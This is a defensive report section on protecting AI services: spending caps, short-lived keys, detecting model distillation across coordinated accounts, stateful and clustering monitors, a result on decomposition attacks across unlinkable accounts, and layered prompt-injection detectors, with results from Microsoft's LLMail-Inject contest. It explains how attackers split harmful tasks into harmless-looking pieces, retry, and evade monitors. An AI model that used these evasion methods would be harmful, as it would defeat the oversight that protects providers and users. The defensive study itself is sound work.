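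Suppose the shop, which normally spends $6,000 a month, sets a monthly limit of $9,000. If it had already spent $6,000 that month, the thief in the example would reach the limit in about 75 minutes. On the first day of the month, it would take almost four hours. The assistant would then stop until someone raised the limit, so the shop needs another way to answer customers, such as a contact form.

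The limit also takes effect late. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that limits on the Gemini API have a delay of about ten minutes and that users pay for what they spend during it. That would be $400 at $40 a minute, or $20,000 at $2,000 a minute. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer on Google's forum reported that usage reached €1,006.55 on a project with a €600 limit. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to set the limit below the largest loss the company could bear and to combine it with a quota.

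Google's *Billing* also lists caps that depend on a customer's payment history, starting at $250 and $2,000 for the two lowest paid tiers. The theft from the Mexican developers cost about $1,700 an hour on average. At that rate, a $2,000 cap would have stopped it after about 70 minutes, plus the delay.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can run up charges. The security company Entro Labs published working AWS keys as an experiment, and attackers began trying them after 17 minutes on average and 9 at the fastest, according to GBHackers (2025). A credential that expired 15 minutes after its creation would often be useless by then. One that lasted an hour would leave the thief in the example about 43 minutes, enough to spend $1,720, compared with the three weeks that METR's thief had.

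Resellers have little use for a credential that expires within the hour, since they sell access by the month. But an intruder who controls the machine that runs the assistant can keep requesting new credentials, and so can anyone who holds a long-term key with permission to create them. The shop therefore has to remove its old long-term keys when it moves to temporary credentials.

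## Detecting model copying and misuse spread over many accounts

A usage baseline for one credential misses abuse that someone has spread over thousands of accounts, each of which behaves like an ordinary customer.

In such cases no single request looks wrong. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. The requests were fraudulent because of who used the answers, and the prompts didn't include that information.

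A prompt used to copy a model can also look ordinary on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A manager at the shop might write the same thing. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

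A company that copies a model needs a very large number of its answers, and collecting them leaves traces. It is much harder to detect someone who wants help with one harmful task, because they may need only a handful of answers.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

The most detailed official account of model copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million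 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The agencies write that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this and offer no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. Some dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

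The companies allegedly sent their requests by several routes. Some requests went directly to the model developers' APIs, while others went through cloud platforms that host the same models or through aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models and strip out details about the user. A grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" hid the country of origin. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another.

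Suppose someone copying a model spreads a million requests a day evenly over five routes, with 2,000 accounts on each. Each account then sends 100 requests a day, fewer than a busy programmer might send, and no provider sees more than a fifth of the total.

The table lists the advisory's main warning signs, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, and adds an innocent explanation for each.

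| Warning sign | What it may mean | Honest customer who would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A program sends the requests | A shop with customers in several time zones |
| New subscription almost immediately at its limit | A copier bought it to add capacity | A company moving a finished application from another provider |
| Unusual ratio of subscription use to API use | Many people or programs share a subscription | A developer who runs coding agents all day |
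| Accounts that act together | One operator controls them | Branches of one company |
| Sudden changes in identifying details | A proxy has rewritten them | Staff whose employer has changed its network |

SecureWorld lists three more signs: similar registration and payment details across accounts, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic. One of these signs alone would give a provider little reason to act, but several in the same group of accounts are good grounds for an investigation.

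### What the AI companies have reported

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that fraudulent accounts had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's requests may have been disproportionately useful for training, since some had Claude grade answers or write out step-by-step reasoning.

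Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. The metadata of Moonshot AI's requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers, so a small sample of an account's conversations could easily contain only ordinary ones.

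Google believes that the campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini aimed to reproduce the model's reasoning in languages other than English. It recognised the campaign in real time and kept the model's internal reasoning from the attacker. Google (2026) also reports frequent attempts by private companies all over the world, so a provider that looked only for Chinese companies would miss some of them. OpenAI made its own accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US Congress, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

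In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. An estimate like this can cover only the campaigns a provider has recognised, so the provider would count a copier who had moved to accounts that look unconnected as having stopped.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and both Anthropic and the three agencies call the technique legitimate. The dispute is about whether the accused had permission to distil someone else's model. Liu reports that most leading providers of closed models forbid customers to use outputs for distillation, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China at all. A detector therefore has to do more than recognise that someone is collecting training data. It has to help staff find out who is collecting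 it and what their contract allows. The accusers also have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, cites the campaigns as an argument for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

### Altered answers and the risk to honest customers

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend better detection, sharing information between companies, and altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. A provider can make its answers less useful as training data by limiting the depth of the reasoning, reaching a correct answer by a different path or varying the style. It can also move a suspected copier to a weaker model without notice, because a copier who knew about the change would switch to another account. The agencies say copiers already run quality checks to detect such measures.

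The agencies want providers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, which requires providers to know who those people are. SecureWorld doubts that software can reliably distinguish someone copying a model from a large business customer or someone running a benchmark. It adds that heavy users may now wonder whether the answers they get are worse than they should be.

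Suppose 2,000 of a provider's million business accounts belong to copiers. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would flag 1,800 copier accounts and 4,990 honest ones. Honest customers would soon complain if the provider blocked them, but few would complain if it silently gave them worse answers, so it might never discover how often its detector was wrong. The provider should therefore require stronger evidence before secretly degrading a customer's answers than before asking the customer to verify their account.

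If this happened to the shop, its assistant might begin to misread the returns policy, and staff would probably look for a fault in their own software. The shop can test the assistant every week on a fixed set of questions with known answers, which is much the same check that copiers use. The shop couldn't tell the cause from a sudden drop in the score, but it would have something specific to ask the provider about.

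Help Net Security also mentions differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs so that they reveal less about the model. Stronger noise makes the outputs less accurate and less useful, including for honest customers if the provider applies it to everyone.

### How stateful monitoring groups requests

In stateful monitoring, the provider first decides which requests belong together. It can group them by account, payment method, network, timing, content or a combination of these. It then judges the group as a whole.

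Suppose five accounts open in the same week and each sends an unremarkable 600 requests a day. The accounts share two bank cards, send their requests from one hosting company, and all stop sending requests for the same ten minutes one night. Most of the prompts ask the model to grade answers by the same scoring scheme. Any one of these links could be a coincidence, but together they suggest a single operator collecting training data.

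If the provider misses a link between accounts, it splits a campaign into pieces that each look harmless. If it links accounts too freely, it groups unrelated users who share an office network or copied the same prompt from a popular website, and their combined requests may look like a coordinated campaign.

#### Judging one user's requests together

The covert misuse benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tests detection that groups requests by account, the simplest grouping. The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that strong, unguarded models agreed on, guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. When the researchers put the biology questions directly to GPT-5, they got 1.3% of the answers, because it refused nearly all of them. An attack that spread each task over several harmless-looking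 requests got 50.6%.

In the researchers' detection tests, Llama Guard 3, judging one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for the spread-out requests. Training it on examples of each attack raised the AUCs to 0.89 and 0.76.

The researchers next judged users rather than single prompts. A monitor that looked only at a user's latest requests worked until the attacker added enough ordinary ones to push the suspicious ones out of view. The researchers therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge the user from them. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Padding with ordinary requests still increased false positives considerably.

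This method works only if the provider can attribute all the requests to one user, because the collection starts empty again when an attacker changes accounts.

#### Clustering transcripts across accounts

In a 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 targets, attackers divided their work with Claude Code into tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic discovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe an automatic version of this that groups requests by content, whichever account they come from:

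1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, compares the list with the average of each existing cluster, and adds the conversation to the nearest cluster or starts a new one.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and discards duplicates.
4. If the request itself looks suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the request alongside related ones from other accounts and decides whether to refuse it.

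Comparing a request with a few cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The system added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations with coding agents and other assistants. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, clustering detected 81% to 87% of campaigns, with false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The ordinary monitor detected 75%, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, clustering detected 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both with a false positive rate of 1.47%. At a looser setting, clustering also reduced the number of harmful steps before detection in the slowest cases from 37 to 25.

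The system isn't ready to refuse requests by itself at a large provider, despite these improvements. With a million harmless conversations a day, a rate of 1.47% would mean wrongly interrupting 14,700 of them. Attacks are also likely to be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the advantage of clustering shrank as harmless traffic grew. The test was also generous in counting a campaign as detected as soon as the monitor refused one harmful request, since a persistent attacker might carry on.

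Six red-teamers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of the system and access to its scores. They found that related requests could be split across neighbouring clusters, and that old, ambiguous conversations stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as an attacker's related attempts accumulated, because people tend to reuse variants of the same attack even after changing accounts. This result is useful to any provider that can compare accounts, even one that faces no organised campaigns.

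### When nothing links the accounts

Clustering depends on traces that connect the requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examines what a provider can do without such traces.

Three new accounts might each ask for a different piece of ordinary code. They could belong to three strangers who need the pieces for their own projects, or to one person who can combine the pieces into something harmful. If the wording, accounts, order and times of the requests are the same in both cases, the provider's records are identical, and any rule that relies only on those records will block the strangers whenever it blocks the attacker.

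A more accurate detector can't overcome this limit. Its scores, summaries and measurements of the model's activations all come from the same requests, so they contain no information about who will combine the answers.

#### The price of blocking an attack

Sun and colleagues calculate how well an ideal monitor could do. It has unlimited computing power, the complete history, and exact information about what each request provides, and lacks only information about who combines the answers. To stop a task, it has to withhold a necessary piece, and the least disruptive choice is the piece that the fewest honest users want.

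Suppose ten honest users ask for that piece for every attacker who does. Blocking everyone stops the attack and wrongs ten people. Blocking everyone half the time stops half the attacks and wrongs five people on average. If the attacker has one attempt, the lowest possible attack success rate is

attack success rate = 1 − B ÷ D

where B is the number of honest requests that the provider is willing to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The rate can't fall below zero.

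In the researchers' data, D is 1,998 of the 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5%. If the provider is willing to block only 1% of all honest requests, about 114, even the ideal monitor leaves an attack success rate of about 94% on the task it protects least.

The provider can block attacks much more effectively when it can recognise its customers. If honest requests come from long-standing accounts and the attacker always uses new ones, the provider can refuse the pieces to new accounts. In the most favourable setup the researchers tested, this stopped every single-attempt attack and blocked only 0.8% of honest requests.

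#### What retries do

That advantage disappears when the attacker can try again. With the provider still limited to blocking 1% of honest requests, the attack success rate in the favourable arrangement rose from zero to 37% with two attempts at each piece, and to 92% with sixteen.

If a monitor stops 90% of requests for each of three pieces, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries once for each piece has a 0.1% chance of getting all three. With 50 attempts at each, the chance is about 98%. To prevent this, the provider would have to refuse every request for one of the pieces, from any user.

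Attackers also learn from each attempt because they see whether the request went through, while the provider doesn't find out whether a request it blocked came from an attacker or a student. In simulations, a standard learning program given only the yes-or-no result of each request reached a median attack success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

#### The experiment

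The researchers began with 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity and used 91 for the main tests. Commercial models refused each task when asked directly, and the attacker's own weaker model couldn't complete it alone. The 91 tasks needed 365 pieces of code. For these, the researchers collected 11,393 matched requests, in which an honest user wants the same piece for a harmless purpose. They also added many unrelated everyday requests.

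A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The researchers tested ten policies, including one that did nothing and one with perfect knowledge of what each request provided. They set the thresholds on separate data. The table shows attack success with one attempt at each piece, first for task types related to those used in development and then for new types. "Blocked" is the share of matched honest requests that the policy refused.

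| Policy | Attack success | Blocked | Attack success, new types | Blocked, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, search for similar past requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering with an LLM judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
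| LLM judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| LLM judge with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| LLM judge with a list of pieces supplied | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the pieces | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

None of the ten policies was adequate. In the main test, the best policy within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On new task types, several policies stopped many attacks, but only by refusing a large share of honest requests. When there were many honest requests for the same pieces, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks on new task types succeed on the first attempt, and all of them by the second.

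The defences worked better when few honest users asked for the same pieces. With one matched honest request for each attack request, the judge with a running summary limited attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% with five attempts. Rare and specialised requests are therefore easier to protect than common ones.

The clustering policy, adapted from the design of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, blocked nothing here. This is compatible with the earlier test, where clustering helped to distinguish the attackers' requests from general coding work. Sun and colleagues surrounded the attacks with honest requests for exactly the same things, so finding similar requests no longer helped. Real traffic probably lies between these two tests, but public data can't show where, because nobody outside the attack knows who combined which answers.

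The result is also less discouraging for detecting distillation. An attacker who needs only three answers may leave nothing that links their accounts, but copying a model takes so many answers that defenders have many chances to spot a shared payment card, schedule or proxy.

### Identity checks and other measures outside the theorem

The theorem assumes that attackers can open new accounts with no link to their old ones, that they must get every piece from the service, and that the provider has no evidence beyond the requests and account details it can already see. Measures that change any of these conditions can work even where better analysis of the same records would fail.

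Verifying identity is the most direct defence. If each person can have only one account, the provider can link that person's requests, and a blocked attacker can't just open another account. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers exploited most. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers could also use the identity checks banks already carry out.

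Charging for each new account can help deter attackers even if the provider never learns their names. If an account costs $20 to open, an honest customer pays that once. An attacker who makes 50 attempts at each of three pieces, with a new account every time, pays $3,000, which would put off many individuals. A fee of this size would probably not stop a company, though. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found would have cost $480,000, less than a tenth of even the $5.6 million training cost that the agencies consider an underestimate.

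Other measures limit what people can do with the answers. A provider can reserve some capabilities for approved security researchers, or run code in its own isolated environment without giving the code to the user. It can also wait until an account has a history before allowing sensitive requests. All of these measures make the service less convenient for honest newcomers.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and trouble at work, and a verified account connects those questions to a legal name. The provider may then have to protect the records from hackers and hand them over to courts. People without accepted documents may lose access. Even without formal checks, Anthropic used request metadata to trace some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* cites a social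 media user who said this sounds like an admission that the company can easily identify its users.

Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. With one, a customer could prove to the provider that a trusted body has checked their identity, without revealing their name. If each person could get only one credential, this would limit new accounts without creating a record linking names to prompts. Neither this credential nor an ordinary identity check would stop people from renting out their accounts or using a key stolen from a verified company.

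### What a customer can do and what only the provider can

The shop can apply the same method to its own visitors, using records that the provider lacks. If 40 new customer accounts use the support chat as a free programming assistant, the shop can check whether they share a device, a payment card or a delivery address. Login requirements and message limits also make it slightly harder to misuse the chat through new accounts.

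The shop should also help the provider recognise its traffic as legitimate. Its assistant sends the same standing instructions 100,000 times a day, at all hours and on a narrow range of topics, which looks a little like distillation. A single long-standing account held by a verified business should raise few suspicions, but a company that opens a separate account for each country, all with the same prompts and card, might look like a coordinated group. Such a company can reduce the risk by placing the accounts under one organisation and telling the provider before a large batch job. Where the API allows it, sending a meaningless but stable number for each end user helps the provider see that the requests come from thousands of people.

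A company that offers its own model to others can become a target for model copying. Google expects other businesses with AI models to face extraction attempts soon and, according to IT Brief New Zealand, advises them to watch API access for patterns that resemble copying. Such a company has to do a model provider's work on a smaller scale. It can compare its customers' accounts, check who is behind those with the heaviest use, and forbid distillation in its contract.

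Only the model provider can compare traffic across all its customers, verify their identities, change the answers or close a network of accounts. But its view is incomplete if it also sells its model through other companies' clouds, because those companies may hold the payment and network details. The agencies therefore ask model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share indicators such as addresses, query volumes and timing. Anthropic already shares some indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who should organise wider sharing between competitors, or what legal protection the participants would have.

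## Measuring what several layers achieve together

Most companies with a public assistant will want to run more than one kind of detector on the same traffic. But if one vendor reports that its detector catches 90% of attacks and another reports 80%, a company can't tell from these figures how many attacks the two would catch together. That depends on how often both miss the same attack.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

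If the shop blocks a message whenever either detector flags it, an attack gets through only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the miss rates multiply. Detectors that miss 10% and 20% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, a combined recall of 98%.

The false positive rate of two detectors used together is nearly the sum of their individual rates. If each detector flags 0.05% of harmless messages, the pair flags just under 0.1%, because almost no harmless message triggers both. On the shop's typical day, with 100 attacks among 100,000 requests, adding the weaker detector would raise attacks caught from 90 to 98 and false alerts from about 50 to about 100.

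In practice, detectors often struggle with the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two detectors that examine the same input:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 2% to 5.6%. The worst possible rate is 10%, when the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing.

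A fair comparison also has to keep the number of false alerts the same. In the PromptShield experiment described earlier, a detector caught 65.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. Suppose the shop can accept 0.1% in total. It could run one such detector at 0.1%, or two equally good ones at 0.05% each. With independent misses, the pair would catch 72.4% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.3, it would catch 65.0%, slightly fewer than the single detector, and the shop would pay for both. (If the false alerts overlapped, the shop could loosen both thresholds a little.)

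### Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest

The best public data on how real detectors combine come from a contest that Microsoft researchers organised in 2024 and 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) describes a simulated assistant that reads and sends email, much like the shop's. Participants wrote emails containing indirect prompt injections. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them.

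An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant sent a message with the right content to the right address. At the hardest of four levels, that message had to include a profit forecast from another email.

Participants faced five defences:

- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's text classifier
- TaskTracker, the activation detector described earlier
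- an LLM judge
- spotlighting, which marks the email as data
- all of these together

The first phase had 40 rounds across four levels and two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. The organisers paid prizes and disclosed how each defence worked, but withheld the assistant's standing instructions, the exact markers used in spotlighting and the name of the email tool. After each attempt, participants learned which steps had succeeded but did not see the detectors' scores or the assistant's answer. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

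Altogether, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 distinct attack prompts. The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, produced 370,724 of the submissions, and fewer than 1% of those succeeded.

The detectors flagged about half of the first-phase submissions. Of the flagged emails, 19% made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. Changing an email to avoid detection apparently often made it less effective against the assistant too. About 21,400 flagged emails met every other condition for success and 3,000 unflagged ones succeeded, so detection stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, even though a fifth of the rounds used only spotlighting, which flags nothing.

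#### Recall alone and in combination

After the contest, the researchers ran the detectors on the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. The text classifier caught 60.4% of them and the LLM judge 99.4%. TaskTracker caught 76.1% when it read the activations of Phi-3 and 88.1% with the newer Phi-4.

If the text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 missed attacks independently, their combined recall would be 1 − 0.396 × 0.239 = 0.905. The observed recall was 0.890. For the two versions of TaskTracker, independence would give 1 − 0.239 × 0.119 = 0.972, but the observed recall was 0.927. The table gives the share of attacks that each combination missed.

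| Combination | Predicted misses if independent | Observed misses | Correlation implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 0.07 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 0.18 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 2.8% | 7.3% | 0.32 |
| Text classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% | – |
| All of these and the LLM judge | 0.007% | 0.2% | – |

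The prediction is nearly right for the text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3, which work in different ways. The two versions of TaskTracker use the same method and the same kind of training data, and together they missed more than twice as many attacks as predicted. Adding a weak detector of a different kind can therefore help almost as much as adding a stronger one of the same kind. Adding TaskTracker on Phi-3 to the version on Phi-4 raised recall from 88.1% to 92.7%. The text classifier caught far fewer attacks alone, but adding it instead raised recall to 92.4%.

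Predictions that assume detectors miss attacks independently become less accurate as more detectors are added. Under that assumption, about two of the 25,323 attacks would get past all four detectors, but about 50 did. The LLM judge alone missed about 150, so the other three detectors still helped.

#### False positives of the full stack

The text classifier flagged none of 1,000 genuine business emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, while the two versions of TaskTracker wrongly flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the LLM judge 5.0%. If these false positives were independent, 14% of the emails would trigger at least one detector. In the test, 10% did, because some emails triggered several. Overlap between detectors thus has the advantage of reducing the number of harmless messages a stack flags.

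The researchers acknowledge that even 10% is too high for everyday use. If the shop's employees receive 2,000 harmless emails a day, the stack would flag 200 of them. A buyer also shouldn't combine the 10% with the 99.8% recall, because the two tests used different thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds of the text classifier and TaskTracker at 0.99 for the recall test, but used the contest's thresholds for the Enron test.

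#### How many teams succeeded

A recall of 99.8% seems to leave attackers little hope, but teams could keep trying. The contest therefore also measured the share of teams attempting a round that eventually solved it. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, the results were:

| Defence | Share of teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
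| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% |
| All together | 16.6% |

The full stack nearly halved attackers' success rate compared with the best single defence, but one team in six still got through. Multiplying the four separate success rates would have predicted 4.4%. Teams that beat one defence were probably more skilled than average and so more likely to beat the others, even where the detectors worked differently. The teams that took on the full stack may also have been unusually persistent.

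Among teams that succeeded in the first phase, the mean number of attempts before the first success was 89 against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the LLM judge. The standard deviations were much larger, at 426, 519 and 948, so many teams must have succeeded after far fewer attempts than the mean, while a few needed thousands. These figures leave out teams that never succeeded, and teams often reused a strategy from one round in the next. A security team therefore can't assume it will have 500 attempts to notice an attacker.

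#### The second phase

The second phase ran for five weeks in March and April 2025, with 24 rounds at the two easier levels. The organisers updated Prompt Shield, ran TaskTracker on newer models and rewrote the LLM judge's instructions. They also told the assistant more firmly to ignore instructions in emails, removed special control markers from incoming text, and blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them.

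Nobody beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini in this phase. The result depended on the model as well as the detectors, since a leaderboard screenshot shows three successes against the full stack on the weaker Phi-3. The lack of successes on GPT-4o-mini also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If 30 teams had seriously tried, for example, a rate of nearly 10% per team could plausibly have produced none.

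Because the organisers made all the changes at once, the contest can't show which of them worked. The attacks also changed between phases. The original text classifier caught 42.5% of the second-phase attacks that triggered the email tool, down from 60.4% in the first phase. TaskTracker on Phi-4 improved from 88.1% to 99.8%. Recall measured before attackers adapt may therefore be too high or too low afterwards.

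#### Old models and a single task

The contest tested only one kind of harmful action, sending an email, and both of its models are now old. The researchers later replayed the attacks unchanged on models outside the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign (a model trained to resist prompt injection), and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Earlier collections of agent attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time.

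In a further test, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on the methods that had worked in the contest. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

These tests measure the model's own resistance, which is another layer in any real system, and none included a separate detector. Newer models generally did better, but even a 2% attack success rate means detectors are still needed. Results also carry over imperfectly from one task to another. When the same emails went to a simulated coding agent built on GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 58% to 37%.

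### Which detectors work well together

Other experiments also suggest that combining different methods works better than adding more detectors of one kind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested fixed rules and several LLM judges on agents' proposed actions, 560 of which the detectors should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and adding one judge reduced this to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

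Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the combined miss rate by the average logarithm of the separate miss rates. Two detectors score 2 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. They score somewhat more than 1 if one is better but misses only attacks that the other also misses. Pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, while the rules paired with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Applied to the contest, the same calculation gives about 1.5 for the two versions of TaskTracker and 1.9 for the text classifier paired with TaskTracker on Phi-3.

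Improving one detector doesn't always improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions it passed to a person for review as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, so a company that already used the judges would have gained no protection. On an unfamiliar collection of actions, the rules missed 52.9%. The experiment also didn't include attackers who adapted to the detectors, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

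The shop can make the same comparison for its own detectors if it records each one's verdict on every test attack. Suppose it tests Prompt Shields and an LLM judge on 500 attacks, with these results:

| | Judge catches it | Judge misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields catches it | 300 | 60 |
| Prompt Shields misses it | 100 | 40 |

Prompt Shields has a recall of 72% and the judge 80%. If their misses were independent, 28 attacks would be expected to get past both, but 40 did. If the shop already has the judge, the most important figure is the 60 attacks that only Prompt Shields caught. A similar table for harmless messages would show how many extra false alerts Prompt Shields would add.

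That drawback can outweigh the benefit. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared combinations of 15 jailbreak defences, using attacks they had selected because they worked well against unprotected models. On GPT-5.4-mini, two guardrails that screened only prompts cut the attack success rate by 90.4%. A larger system, with two guardrails on prompts and two on responses, cut it by 92.3%. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the two prompt guardrails wrongly refused 1.2% and the larger system 8.0%. Given those results, a shop would probably prefer the two prompt guardrails. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though, the larger system had a clearer advantage, cutting the attack success rate by 96.1%, compared with 84.8% for the two prompt guardrails, so the choice depends partly on the model.

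### Why other stacks failed

The second phase of the contest had much more encouraging results than most adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, automated search beat every detector. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a stack of filters that completely stopped conventional jailbreaks on a set of very dangerous questions, but an attack that defeated the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of those questions.

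The attackers in these studies received different feedback. In the STACK experiment, they could tell which layer had blocked a request. Participants in Microsoft's contest learned only whether the detectors as a group had flagged their email, so in the full-stack rounds they didn't know which detector to target next. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* also received a confidence score, which shows whether a failed attempt came close.

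The contest's participants also made fewer attempts. In the first phase, 292 teams averaged about 1,270 submissions each, or about 32 per round if spread evenly over 40 rounds, although teams concentrated on some rounds far more than others. The automated search could make 800 attempts at each goal, and the STACK attack used about 500 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

The goals differed too. A jailbreaker writes the whole prompt and succeeds by getting a harmful answer. Contest participants controlled only one of several emails and had to make the assistant call a tool with exactly the right details while the user was asking for something else. Of the 7,200 unflagged emails that triggered the tool, fewer than half met all the conditions.

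Because the studies differ in all three respects at once, we can't tell from them which difference matters most. The contest is good evidence about people who make tens or hundreds of attempts with limited feedback, as most outsiders who email the shop probably do, but weak evidence about someone with an automated search and a copy of the detectors.

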